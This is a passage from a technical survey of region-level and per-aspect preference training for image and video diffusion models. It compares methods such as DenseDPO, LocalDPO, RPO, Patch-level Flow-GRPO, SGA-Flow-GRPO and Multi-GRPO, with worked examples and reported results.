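*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) had already used a similar idea for images. It generates both images in a pair from the same noisy sample, so they differ only in fine details, and reports much faster training than Diffusion-DPO.

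Training on matching pairs with one label per clip preserved the motion but gave worse visual quality and text alignment than plain DPO. Wu and colleagues point out that similar clips give the model less variety to learn from. The loss can also push the model away from the parts of the losing clip that look like real footage, which make up much of the clip in matching pairs.

### One label for five different seconds

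Matching motion also makes it possible to compare the clips second by second, because the same moment shows the same action in both. DenseDPO splits five-second clips into segments of one second and asks annotators for a preference on each. The loss adds up the segments, with a label l of +1 where clip A is better and −1 where clip B is better:

loss = −log σ(−β · Σ l · (s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose two clips show the same dancer. Clip A is better in seconds 1, 2 and 5, but its dancer has a third arm in seconds 3 and 4.

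| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better clip | A | A | B | B | A |
| Segment label | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Label from one choice of A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

An annotator who has to choose between two five-second clips might well pick clip A, even if a third arm appears in it for two seconds. That choice mislabels those two seconds as preferred, and training on it pushes the generator toward producing the third arm.

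To calculate the effect on the loss, suppose β = 500 and there are two possible updates. The first moves the model toward clip A in every second, so s(A) − s(B) is −0.001 throughout. The second moves it toward whichever clip is better in each second, so the difference is −0.001 in seconds 1, 2 and 5 and +0.001 in seconds 3 and 4.

| Update | Loss with one label | Loss with segment labels |
|---|---|---|
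| Toward A in every second | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Toward the better clip in each second | 0.47 | 0.08 |

With one label, the loss is lowest for the update that includes the third arm. Such cases are common. In more than 60% of the pairs that Wu and colleagues labeled by segment, annotators preferred each clip for at least one second.

Segment labels also make more pairs usable for training. When annotators compared 30,000 pairs of whole clips, about 20,000 ended as ties, which DPO can't use. With segment labels, more than 80% of pairs had at least one second with a clear winner. Labeling 10,000 pairs by segment took about as long as labeling 30,000 pairs of whole clips.

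### What segment labels achieved

The table shows scores from the VisionReward model on 128 prompts with difficult motion. The first three rows with human labels required similar amounts of annotation time.

| Training data | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| 30,000 independent pairs, human labels per clip | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
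| 30,000 matching pairs, human labels per clip | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| 10,000 matching pairs, human labels per second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| 55,000 matching pairs, GPT o3 labels per second | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |

DenseDPO matches plain DPO on the first three qualities without losing any motion. VisionReward didn't supply the training labels, so the model wasn't trained directly to score well on it. People who compared clips made from the same prompts also saw more motion with DenseDPO than with plain DPO, and about the same quality otherwise.

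The gain comes from using a separate label for each second, not from annotators judging short segments more carefully than whole clips. Wu and colleagues tested this by combining the segment labels into one label per clip by majority vote and training on those. The results were almost the same as with ordinary labels for matching clips.

They also tested the effect of discarding or flipping labels. Flipping 40% of them hurt more than discarding half, which they take as a sign that label quality matters more than quantity. Counting may explain this result. If each wrong label cancels a right one, flipping 40% leaves a net signal of 20%, discarding half leaves 50%, and flipping 20% leaves 60%. Visual quality follows the same order, at 0.250 with 40% flipped, 0.305 with half discarded, 0.368 with 20% flipped, and 0.376 with the full set.

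Short segments also made automatic labeling practical. Labels from GPT o3, a general model, matched human preferences on 70% of one-second segments but only 53% of five-second clips, barely above chance. Taking a majority vote over its segment labels raised its accuracy on whole clips to 71%, compared with 62% for VisionReward. Part of this accuracy depended on querying the model twice, with the clips in opposite order, and treating contradictory answers as ties.

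Training on GPT o3's labels (last row of the table) gave slightly worse results than training on human labels, even with 5.5 times as many videos. Some of GPT o3's errors are probably systematic, since the extra data should have made up for random ones.

Each of these labels covers the full frame. If clip B has a better arm in second 3 but a worse face, the annotator still has to choose one clip.

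### Redrawing part of a real video

*Mind the Generative Details* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocalDPO, a method that builds pairs of videos that differ only inside a mask. The preferred video is real, and the rejected one is the same video after the generator has redrawn the masked region.

The mask comes from a random closed shape drawn with smooth Bézier curves in the first frame. The shape then moves and rotates through the following frames. The generator adds noise to the video at a level between 0.75 and 0.95 and removes it step by step. After every step, the method keeps the generator's result only inside the mask M and restores the original elsewhere:

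next latent = M ⊙ generated latent + (1 − M) ⊙ original latent with the same amount of noise

The areas inside and outside the mask have the same noise level, so the generator can continue normally. The finished clip matches the real one outside the mask and contains the generator's mistakes inside it, such as flicker or lost detail. One partial run produces a preference pair, whereas plain DPO needs at least two full videos and someone to compare them.

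The loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with two changes. It counts errors only inside the mask and divides by the mask's share of the latent, so a region covering 10% of the clip carries as much weight as one covering half. It also gives more weight to pairs with heavier noise, up to twice as much at the highest noise level. Huang and colleagues add the ordinary DPO loss and a small amount of ordinary training on the real videos, because learning only from local differences could make the model worse at generating the scene as a whole.

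No person judges these pairs. The method assumes that real footage is better than whatever the generator puts in its place. This assumption is safe when the generator is weak, but less so when it is strong enough to fill in a patch of grass that may look as good as the original. The masks are also random rather than based on human marks, so LocalDPO tests whether a loss restricted to a region works, but doesn't test whether using human marks would give better regions.

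The training set has 63,000 high-quality clips from the stock-footage site Pexels. The next table shows how each part of the loss affects two automatic scores for the look of the frames generated by CogVideoX-2B.

| Loss | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.628 | 0.659 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.630 | 0.652 |
| Ordinary DPO and training on real videos | 0.631 | 0.651 |
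| Both, plus the loss inside the mask | 0.650 | 0.708 |

Training on the same pairs with the ordinary loss brought almost no improvement. The winning and losing clips are mostly identical, so the useful difference is a small part of the total error. Restricting the loss to the mask made the pairs useful. However, dividing the loss by the mask's share of the clip also strengthens the training signal, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of knowing where the clips differ.

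Real videos alone don't explain the gain either. When Huang and colleagues paired each real clip with a fully generated one, imaging quality was 0.658, about the same as without training. The two clips in each pair differ in so many ways that the model can tell them apart without learning which details are wrong.

In a user study, 20 participants compared LocalDPO with plain DPO and with ordinary fine-tuning on the real clips, using 50 prompts. LocalDPO won on every aspect, with a reported average win rate of 88.9%. In automatic scoring, imaging quality rose for all three generators tested, but the motion score for CogVideoX-2B fell from 0.77 to 0.72 on one set of prompts and from 0.38 to 0.31 on another. The benefit seems to be mainly in sharpness and detail.

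LocalDPO also scored higher than DenseDPO on most measures, but this is weak evidence about the method that Wu and colleagues designed. The DenseDPO version in this comparison uses clips generated from independent noise and labels from a reward model, so it lacks the original's matching motion and human judgments.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a related method in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*. They make a losing clip by replacing only the first and last frames of a real one, which should teach the model how a physical event begins and ends. They combine these pairs with others that target motion, the match with the text, and the clip as a whole. With 21,000 real videos as training data, the combined method scored higher on a physics benchmark than plain DPO did with the same videos.

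### Making pairs from written critiques

The losing clip in LocalDPO is a damaged version of a good one. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead start with a flawed image and try to improve it, using the RPO method mentioned earlier.

RPO builds on the idea of rich feedback. RAHF was not publicly available, so RPO uses the open model LLaVA-Critic to write a short review of how the image departs from its prompt. A second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, turns the review into two or three edits. ControlNet, a network that lets an existing image guide the generator, then redraws the image with these edits while keeping most of it unchanged.

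Zhao and colleagues used images from RichHF-18K to choose between sources of feedback. They asked GPT-4o for editing instructions based on different kinds of information, including the dataset's misaligned keywords and heatmaps, and LLaVA-Critic's text. They chose the critic's text, which led to much better edits than GPT-4o's own analysis. Surprisingly, GPT-4o did better with no analysis than when it first wrote its own. Reward models scored all these edits, so the comparison doesn't show which ones people would prefer.

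An edit can also make an image worse, so RPO scores both versions with ImageReward and makes the higher-scoring one the winner. The edited image won in about 60% of cases, and the remaining pairs were still usable with the original image as the winner.

The main test starts from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model already trained on 100,000 human-labeled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. It compares the benefit of training on another 100,000 human-labeled pairs with the benefit of training on 100,000 RPO pairs.

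| Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | 20.66 | 0.278 | 0.2650 |
| 200,000 human | 20.74 | 0.364 | 0.2657 |
| 100,000 human and 100,000 from RPO | 20.75 | 0.440 | 0.2663 |

The synthetic pairs appear to be at least as useful as human ones, but their only large advantage is on ImageReward, the same model used to pick the preferred image in each pair. Relabeling the first 100,000 human pairs with ImageReward alone, without any critiques or edits, raised that score from 0.278 to 0.391. On SDXL, a larger model, adding RPO pairs raised ImageReward from 0.918 to 0.935 and slightly lowered PickScore. Zhao and colleagues used no human raters, and they acknowledge that the SDXL images show no significant improvement in visual quality.

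RPO also discards information during training. The critique may list only the dog's color as an error, but the Diffusion-DPO loss compares the two whole images. Since the edit leaves most of the picture nearly unchanged, the difference between the two versions could provide a mask for a loss like LocalDPO's.

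## Reinforcement learning with a reward for each region

LocalDPO and RPO prepare their preference pairs before training begins, so the pairs don't change as the generator improves. Reinforcement learning samples new outputs from the generator throughout training, so each update responds to mistakes the generator still makes. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be computed from the boxes that ARGUS outputs as text.

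### How Flow-GRPO works

Flow-GRPO (Liu et al., 2025) applies GRPO, the algorithm used to train ImageDoctor and ARGUS, to image generators. The generator produces a group of images, called rollouts, for the same prompt, and a reward model scores each one. As before, a rollout's advantage A is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. The update makes the denoising steps that produced a rollout more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

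A deterministic sampler would give no probabilities to raise or lower, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step. In the notation of the earlier sampling formula, the version that Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, describe is

next image = current image + Δt · (v + σ² / (2t) · n) + σ · √|Δt| · fresh noise

Here v is the predicted velocity, Δt is the (negative) change in t, and σ sets the amount of fresh noise. The term n = x(t) + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. The formula removes slightly more of the old noise to offset the noise it adds, so the finished images should follow the same distribution as those from the deterministic sampler.

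For the update, Flow-GRPO compares the weights being trained with the slightly older weights that produced the rollouts. For each denoising step, the ratio r is the probability of that step under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. With a clipping limit of 0.2, for example, training maximizes the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. If A is 1.34, the term grows with r until r reaches 1.2 and then stays at 1.61, so there is no benefit in making the step still more likely. For a negative advantage, the benefit of making a step less likely stops at 0.8. Clipping thus prevents one lucky group from changing the generator too much. A separate penalty discourages the generator from drifting away from its original version.

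This algorithm applies the same advantage to every denoising step and every part of the image. Deng and colleagues instead give each step its own reward. They finish denoising each intermediate image with the deterministic sampler, score the result, and use the change in score from one step to the next as the reward. These rewards still don't show which part of the image improved.

### From one advantage to a map

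Flow-GRPO can use a different advantage at each location because of how it adds noise. The noise is independent at every location, so the logarithm of a step's probability is a sum with one term per location:

log probability = constant − Σ (sampled value − expected value)² / (2 · σ² · |Δt|)

Training can therefore raise the probability of the background in a rollout while lowering that of the hand.

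DenseFlow-GRPO, the method that Guo and colleagues built around ImageDoctor, adds a local reward to the image score before calculating the advantages:

reward at a location = image score + local reward from the heatmap

The method also calculates the mean and standard deviation across the group separately for each location. Guo and colleagues don't specify how a heatmap value becomes a reward, but a flaw on the map presumably lowers the reward at that location.

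Patch-level Flow-GRPO, from Li and colleagues, uses the boxes that ARGUS draws around defects:

reward at a location = image score − λ · M

The image score comes from an existing model such as ImageReward. M is close to 1 inside a box and 0 far from any box, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four rollouts have image scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Rollout 1 is the most attractive, but it has a deformed hand, so it gets a penalty of 0.5.

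| Rollout | Image score | Advantage from the image score | Reward at the hand | Advantage at the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.34 | 0.5 | −1.52 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.8 | +0.51 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.45 | 0.9 | +1.18 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −1.34 | 0.7 | −0.17 |

With image scores alone, training reinforces everything in rollout 1, including the bad hand. If the penalty were part of the image score, all of rollout 1 would have an advantage of −1.52, and training would discourage its good background too. The local penalty lowers the advantage only where the defect is.

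Li and colleagues blur the edges of the boxes with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1.5 latent locations. In the example, this makes the signal change gradually between the hand and its surroundings. Where M has fallen to 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 and the advantage of rollout 1 is −0.51.

The method also reduces the penalty when ARGUS has low confidence in a detection. It calculates this confidence from the probabilities that ARGUS assigned to the box coordinates it output. The main description removes the penalty below a confidence of 0.3, while the appendix describes a gradual reduction below the same value. With no penalty, the advantage at the hand returns to +1.34. This protects sound hands from false alarms, but training can also reinforce a bad hand that ARGUS detected with low confidence.

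The two methods treat the rest of the image differently. In DenseFlow-GRPO, the background of rollout 1 keeps its advantage of +1.34. Patch-level Flow-GRPO multiplies the local update by M a second time, which reduces it to zero outside the boxes. Rollout 3 has a good hand, with an advantage of +1.18 in that region, but it has no box, so its M is 0 and it gets no local update. The published formula therefore discourages the bad hand but doesn't directly reinforce the good ones.

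The penalty also has no effect unless at least one rollout lacks the defect. If all four have it, their rewards at the hand are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and subtracting the mean cancels the penalty. Rollout 1's advantage there is +1.34 again, so training reinforces its bad hand.

### Why the rollouts have to line up

Comparing rewards at a fixed location makes sense only if that location shows the same thing in every rollout. Suppose rollout 1 has a hand where the other three rollouts have a plain wall. Walls rarely have defects, so the hand gets a lower reward unless it is perfect. The generator could then learn to move hands out of view instead of drawing them better.

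Ordinary Flow-GRPO makes such mismatches likely because it adds noise from the first step, when the layout is not yet settled. Li and colleagues therefore start all four rollouts from the same noise and use the deterministic sampler until t falls to 0.3, so the rollouts are identical up to that point. In the remaining steps, each rollout receives its own noise, which mainly affects details.

In images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, Li and colleagues found that matching patches moved an average of 1.8 pixels between rollouts that shared early steps and more than 15 pixels between rollouts that didn't. For a 35 × 35 box, about the median size in their test of ARGUS, a sideways shift of 1.8 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.90, and a shift of 15 pixels reduces it to 0.40.

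Structural fidelity is the percentage of outputs for the Achilles-Benchmark prompts that show the requested subject without a defect. It fell from 85.60 to 70.25 without the shared steps. Ordinary Flow-GRPO, which has no regional reward, reached 69.45, so regional penalties added only 0.80 points when the rollouts were not aligned.

The shared steps may also help without regional penalties. If rollouts differ only in details, even a single score per image mostly reflects those details, as with the matching pairs in DenseDPO. Li and colleagues didn't test shared steps with image scores alone, so their results don't show how much of the gain requires regional penalties.

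Splitting worked best between t = 0.2 and t = 0.4. Splitting later leaves the rollouts so similar that there is little to compare, and splitting much earlier lets objects move. Because the rollouts share a layout, they also share its mistakes. If a third leg is already fixed at t = 0.3, all four rollouts will have it and the penalty cancels out. The large gains in fidelity suggest that many defects can still change at that stage, or that training on the late steps also improves the early ones, since the same weights are used at every step.

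Deng and colleagues found that nearly all late steps lowered the predicted reward at a common noise setting, so they adjust the noise for each step to avoid this. Li and colleagues' published sampling formula lacks the correction for old noise, and they acknowledge that their rollouts don't follow exactly the same distribution as those of a fully stochastic sampler.

### ImageDoctor as a reward

Guo and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,300 iterations on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, using several rewards. They tested the results on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, with three automatic scorers.

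| Reward used for tuning | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| RAHF scores | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| ImageDoctor scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

Adding heatmaps improved all three results. On ImageReward, about a quarter of the total gain came from the heatmaps and the rest from ImageDoctor's aspect scores. On CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, the heatmaps contributed almost three quarters of the gain.

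Guo and colleagues describe the result as a 10% improvement over scalar reward models, which matches the rise in ImageReward from 1.002 to 1.100. That comparison changes the reward model as well as adding regions, so ImageDoctor's own scores, at 1.029, are a fairer baseline for the heatmaps. The percentage also has no clear meaning, because ImageReward was trained on rankings and its scale has no natural zero.

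These scorers each give one number for the whole image, so they don't show whether DenseFlow-GRPO removes local flaws, its main purpose. Guo and colleagues report neither a count of artifacts nor a human comparison of the tuned generators. Their evidence on local flaws is a set of example pictures in which DenseFlow-GRPO avoids artifacts that appear with Flow-GRPO. They also don't describe any step that keeps objects in the same place across rollouts, so some of the local comparisons may be between different objects, such as a hand and a wall.

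### ARGUS as a reward

Li and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev for 1,000 iterations with four rollouts per prompt. They checked the results in several ways that don't depend on ARGUS. They used HumanRefiner, the separate evaluator for human figures, to measure the share of images without anomalies. Fifteen people with backgrounds in digital art, photography or computer vision compared 300 pairs of outputs from the tuned and original models, with three judgments per pair. Li and colleagues also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and a sharp rise after tuning suggests unwanted changes in the generator's images.

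| Method | Structural fidelity | Free of anomalies (HumanRefiner) | Human preference over the original | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.16 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 18.42 |
| Fine-tuning on high-quality images | 66.85 | Not reported | 55.4% | 19.35 |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.45 | 44.5% | 42.1% | 24.50 |
| DanceGRPO, a similar method | 71.60 | Not reported | 47.8% | 22.10 |
| LocalDPO with ARGUS masks | Not reported | 60.5% | 58.3% | 20.27 |
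| Masked inpainting | Not reported | 68.2% | 62.5% | 21.64 |
| Patch-level Flow-GRPO | 85.60 | 74.8% | 82.5% | 18.35 |

The rise in structural fidelity from 62.16 to 85.60 is the least reliable of these results, because ARGUS supplied both the training reward and the test, and the starting value appears to come from an older detector. HumanRefiner avoids both problems. Its share of anomaly-free images rose from 42.2% to 74.8%, and from 41.8% to 71.5% on 1,000 new prompts about people from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

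The human comparison supports the same conclusion, but it doesn't measure general preference because Li and colleagues told the raters to judge structure first and to consider lighting, color and texture only when the structure was about equally good. GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of images on both structure and appearance, chose the tuned model's image 80.2% of the time.

Ordinary Flow-GRPO raised FID to 24.50, and people preferred the original model even though ARGUS found fewer defects in Flow-GRPO's images. Patch-level Flow-GRPO barely changed FID, which fell from 18.42 to 18.35, and Li and colleagues rightly don't claim this as an improvement. The shared early steps may have done as much as the regional reward to keep FID stable, since FID rose to 22.45 without those steps.

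In two smaller tests, the penalty covered the wrong area. With hard-edged boxes, fidelity fell to 83.90 and FID rose to 19.75. Without the adjustment for confidence, fidelity was still 84.15, but FID rose to 21.40. False alarms seem to have little effect on the defect count and do more harm to parts of the image that had no defects.

Inpainting is a useful benchmark for the whole approach because it achieves about 80% of the HumanRefiner gain. Tuning the generator works better and needs no repairs afterwards, but it takes a lot of preparation. Training ARGUS took 68 hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 18 hours for tuning FLUX.1-dev, and first required 600,000 annotated images.

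Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of LocalDPO that used masks from ARGUS instead of random ones. Both methods therefore had information about where the defects were, but the adapted LocalDPO reached only 60.5% on HumanRefiner. Evidently, the way a method trains on the defective regions also matters. However, LocalDPO was designed for video and for pairs with real footage as the winner, so the adapted version may not show it at its best.

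Patch-level Flow-GRPO uses a reward that detects deformed hands and assigns that reward to the hand. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, because Li and colleagues didn't run Flow-GRPO with ARGUS's verdict as a single score for the whole image.

The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Structural fidelity rose from 54.82 to 81.50 with the regional reward and to 58.20 with ordinary Flow-GRPO. FID stayed at about 20 with the regional reward but rose to 26.40 with Flow-GRPO.

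### Separate credit for each piece of text

*Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of location, through an experiment on text in images. The paper notes that text-recognition software often corrects what it reads. If a generator draws "coffee" with a misshapen letter, the software may still output "coffee", and training then reinforces the misshapen letter.

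The reward model, TextDART, finds each piece of text in an image and transcribes it, using special symbols for malformed characters. It doesn't receive the requested wording, so it can't use that wording to fill in missing or malformed text. Each piece of text then gets two scores. One measures how closely the transcription matches the request, and the other falls as the share of malformed characters rises. If one of the six letters in "coffee" is malformed, the second score is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

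The training method, SCANNER, handles objects whose position varies between rollouts differently from Patch-level Flow-GRPO. It compares the regions that depict the same phrase from the prompt, wherever they appear in each rollout. If a poster's subtitle is at the top in one rollout and at the bottom in another, SCANNER compares the two subtitles and applies each one's advantage to the region where it appears. Hu and colleagues criticize methods based on heatmaps because the same position may show different things in different rollouts.

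Matching by phrase can also handle missing content, which the heatmaps from RichHF-18K can't locate. If one rollout lacks the subtitle, it gets a reward of 0 for that phrase, and SCANNER applies the resulting advantage to the area where the other rollouts put the subtitle. This fails only if the phrase is missing from every rollout. It could in principle work for missing objects too, although the other rollouts may put an object such as a dog in very different places.

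Early in denoising, the position of the text is still unsettled, so SCANNER begins with one advantage for the whole image and gradually shifts to regional advantages as the noise decreases. Hu and colleagues tested SCANNER's parts on Qwen-Image-2512 with English prompts. The table shows word accuracy on the benchmark CVTG-2k and, on OneIG-Bench, edit distance, which measures how much the rendered text differs from the requested text.

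| Training signal | Word accuracy (higher is better) | Edit distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.844 | 24.54 |
| One score for all the text in an image | 0.846 | 18.82 |
| Regional scores averaged into one per image | 0.867 | 19.41 |
| Regional advantages only | 0.857 | 17.26 |
| Image advantage early, regional advantages late | 0.878 | 13.44 |

The averaged scores and the full method use the same regional judgments, so the gap between them comes from how training applies those judgments. Applying them locally clearly helped, but training with regional advantages alone gave lower word accuracy than training with the averaged scores. The best result required both kinds of advantage. SCANNER also calculates its probability ratios differently from Flow-GRPO, which may explain part of the gap.

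On FLUX.1-dev, which is weaker at rendering text, word accuracy rose from 0.503 to 0.834. Flow-GRPO with TextPecker, an earlier reward that also penalizes malformed characters but gives one score per image, reached 0.772. Regional rewards suit text especially well because the prompt specifies exactly what each region should contain.

The papers also reach different conclusions about how finely to divide the probability ratio. Hu and colleagues got the best results with one ratio per phrase. Using one per latent token, the small patch that a transformer processes as a unit, worked less well. Guo and colleagues found ratios for individual pixels unstable. DenseFlow-GRPO therefore uses the whole image's ratio value everywhere and makes only the gradient local. The next method, however, uses one ratio per token and learns faster as a result.

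### Regions from the gradient of a score

*SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a small change at each location would affect a reward model's score, and uses this gradient to set how much of the image's advantage each location receives. It needs no detector or marked regions.

They noticed that the gradient was often largest in areas that had little to do with the prompt. They therefore give the most credit to locations with a small gradient:

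weight = 1 / (1 + e^(g / τ))

Here g is the gradient's size at a location minus the median size across the image, divided by the median absolute deviation. This deviation is the median distance from the median, so a few extreme values barely affect it. The constant τ controls the contrast. The weight lies between 0 and 1, and the advantage at a location is the weight times the advantage of the whole image.

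With τ = 0.1, Yang and colleagues' best setting, the map is close to a binary mask, although they describe it as continuous. By definition, g is at least 1 or at most −1 at half of the locations, so the weights there are above 0.9999 or below 0.0001 before the map is reduced to the token resolution.

This method tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for GenEval, the benchmark for objects, counts, colors and positions, and raised its score from 0.63 to 0.95 in 1,800 steps. Flow-GRPO reached 0.69 after 2,000 steps and 0.92 after 4,800. In tests of the separate parts, most of the faster learning came from calculating a probability ratio for each token, while the gradient map raised the final score somewhat further.

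The map's origin also makes it unlikely to explain the largest gain, a rise in the position score from 0.24 to 0.91. GenEval relies on an object detector and has no gradient, so Yang and colleagues took the gradients from PickScore and ImageReward. PickScore performed at chance level on spatial position in tests by Su and colleagues, so its gradient is unlikely to show which object is in the wrong place.

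### What human marks add

A gradient map redistributes credit but can't change its sign. In the example with four rollouts, the weight for the deformed hand could reduce the advantage of rollout 1 from +1.34 to almost 0. It couldn't produce the −1.52 that results from a marked defect, so training might stop reinforcing the deformed hand but wouldn't discourage it.

The weights can also work against the purpose of the training when an image scores badly. If a flaw lowers the score, the gradient may be large there because fixing the flaw would raise the score. The flaw then gets a small weight, and training discourages it less than the sound parts of the image. Xing and colleagues did the opposite in Focus-N-Fix and used the locations with the largest gradient as the region to fix. They worked with a safety classifier and Yang and colleagues with preference models, so both choices may suit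 their setting, but a large gradient doesn't have one fixed meaning.

Human marks also contain information that a scalar reward may lack altogether. PickScore is almost unrelated to plausibility, so there is little reason to expect its gradient to locate deformed hands. Guo and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They compared a gradient map from CLIP, the network behind PickScore, with the human misalignment heatmaps in RichHF-18K. The correlation (CC) was 0.015, compared with 0.225 for ImageDoctor. On AUC-Judd, where 0.5 is chance, the gradient map scored 0.643 and ImageDoctor 0.801. The gradient was slightly larger where people saw a mismatch, but the relationship was far too weak for it to replace their marks.

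Gradients need no annotation, work with any differentiable reward, and don't become outdated when a new generator makes new kinds of mistakes. They may be good enough to find the part of an image that matters to a prompt, which is what Yang and colleagues use them for.

The comparison with CLIP tests only the maps, not the generators trained with them. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tuned the same generator with both gradient maps and regions learned from human marks. Their results can't be compared across papers because one team trained for objects and positions and the other for correct anatomy. A fair test would use one generator, one image score and the same shared early steps, and change only the source of the regions. It should also include random boxes and a run that uses ARGUS's verdict as a single score, because LocalDPO improved a generator with random masks and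 part of ARGUS's benefit may not depend on location.

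## Combining aspect scores into one training signal

To tune a generator, a developer has to know which of two outputs is better overall. Regional rewards don't remove this need, since Patch-level Flow-GRPO subtracts its penalties from a single score for the whole image. Separate scores for aesthetics and faithfulness show which image is better only when one scores higher on both. Otherwise, the developer needs a rule for trading one aspect against another. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

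### The weights decide the winner

Suppose image A scores 0.9 on aesthetics and 0.4 on faithfulness, while image B scores 0.6 and 0.8.

| Weight on aesthetics | Weight on faithfulness | Image A | Image B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | A |

The winner changes at an aesthetics weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Weights of 0.55 and 0.60 would therefore train the generator in opposite directions on this pair, although few people could justify choosing one over the other.

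A weighted sum can also rank a compromise below more extreme images. Image C scores 0.72 on aesthetics and 0.58 on faithfulness, so it is more faithful than A and more beautiful than B, but no choice of weights gives it the highest total. C comes closest when aesthetics has a weight of 4/7, where A and B tie at 0.69 and C reaches 0.66.

Finding good weights takes repeated training runs, and the number of possible combinations grows with each added aspect. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticizes weighted sums for requiring this search and for handling conflicting goals poorly.

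### Equal weights on unequal scales

Equal weights don't give two aspects equal influence if one of them varies more. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so an aspect with a wide spread dominates the sum. In this hypothetical group, text accuracy varies 20 times as much as image quality:

| Rollout | Text accuracy | Image quality | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalization |
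|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.85 | +1.28 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 | −0.59 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.84 | +0.59 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.87 | −1.28 | −0.32 |

The advantages from the sum are almost the same as those from text accuracy alone (+1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and −1.26). Training would discourage rollout 2, which has the best image quality, and reinforce rollout 3, which has the worst.

The last column uses the remedy in *Multi-GRPO*. It first calculates an advantage for each aspect from that aspect's own mean and standard deviation, and then combines the M results:

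advantage = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_M A_M) / M

The weights are still there, but they now apply to scores with the same spread.

The test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and prompts for images with text in a particular color. It combined rewards for text accuracy and text color with PickScore. The baseline used Flow-GRPO to optimize the equally weighted sum of these three rewards.

| Method | Text color | Text accuracy | PickScore |
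|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO on the sum | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO without dividing by M | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

Scores on every aspect improved over the original model. Standard Multi-GRPO scored much higher than the weighted sum on PickScore and slightly lower on text accuracy. Without the division by M, it scored higher than the weighted sum on all three aspects. Removing the division also triples every advantage, which makes the updates stronger and may explain part of that version's lead.

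Unlike the baseline, Multi-GRPO also uses rollouts that share their early denoising steps and then branch, so it can score an early step by the average reward of several finished images. Branching alone generally improved all three rewards, though PickScore only slightly. Also normalizing the rewards separately raised PickScore further.

Normalization can amplify noise when the images in a group barely differ on some aspect. If four quality scores lie within 0.001 of one another, the differences may be noise, but dividing by their standard deviation gives them as much influence as a large gap in text accuracy.

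### Beauty against faithfulness

Aspects can still conflict when their scores are on the same scale. Researchers have most often measured the conflict between aesthetics and faithfulness. *POET* (2025) trains a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the generator. Adding an aesthetics reward raised the aesthetics result from 0.476 to 0.818 but lowered alignment with the prompt from 0.561 to 0.424. The rewritten prompts often added objects or ornament, which drew attention away from the main subject.

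The same conflict appears when developers tune the generator itself. In the UnifiedReward-Flex paper, Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on several existing reward models and measured aesthetics with a separate predictor. Here, GenEval and T2I-CompBench measure faithfulness.

| Reward used for tuning | Aesthetic score | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.13 | 62.18 | 48.57 |
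| HPSv2 | 6.23 | 58.43 | 44.84 |
| HPSv3 | 6.37 | 61.14 | 46.46 |
| PickScore | 6.42 | 58.76 | 45.92 |

All three rewards made the images more attractive but less faithful. This trade-off came from the human votes behind the reward models, or from what the models learned from those votes, rather than from a developer's choice to favor beauty.

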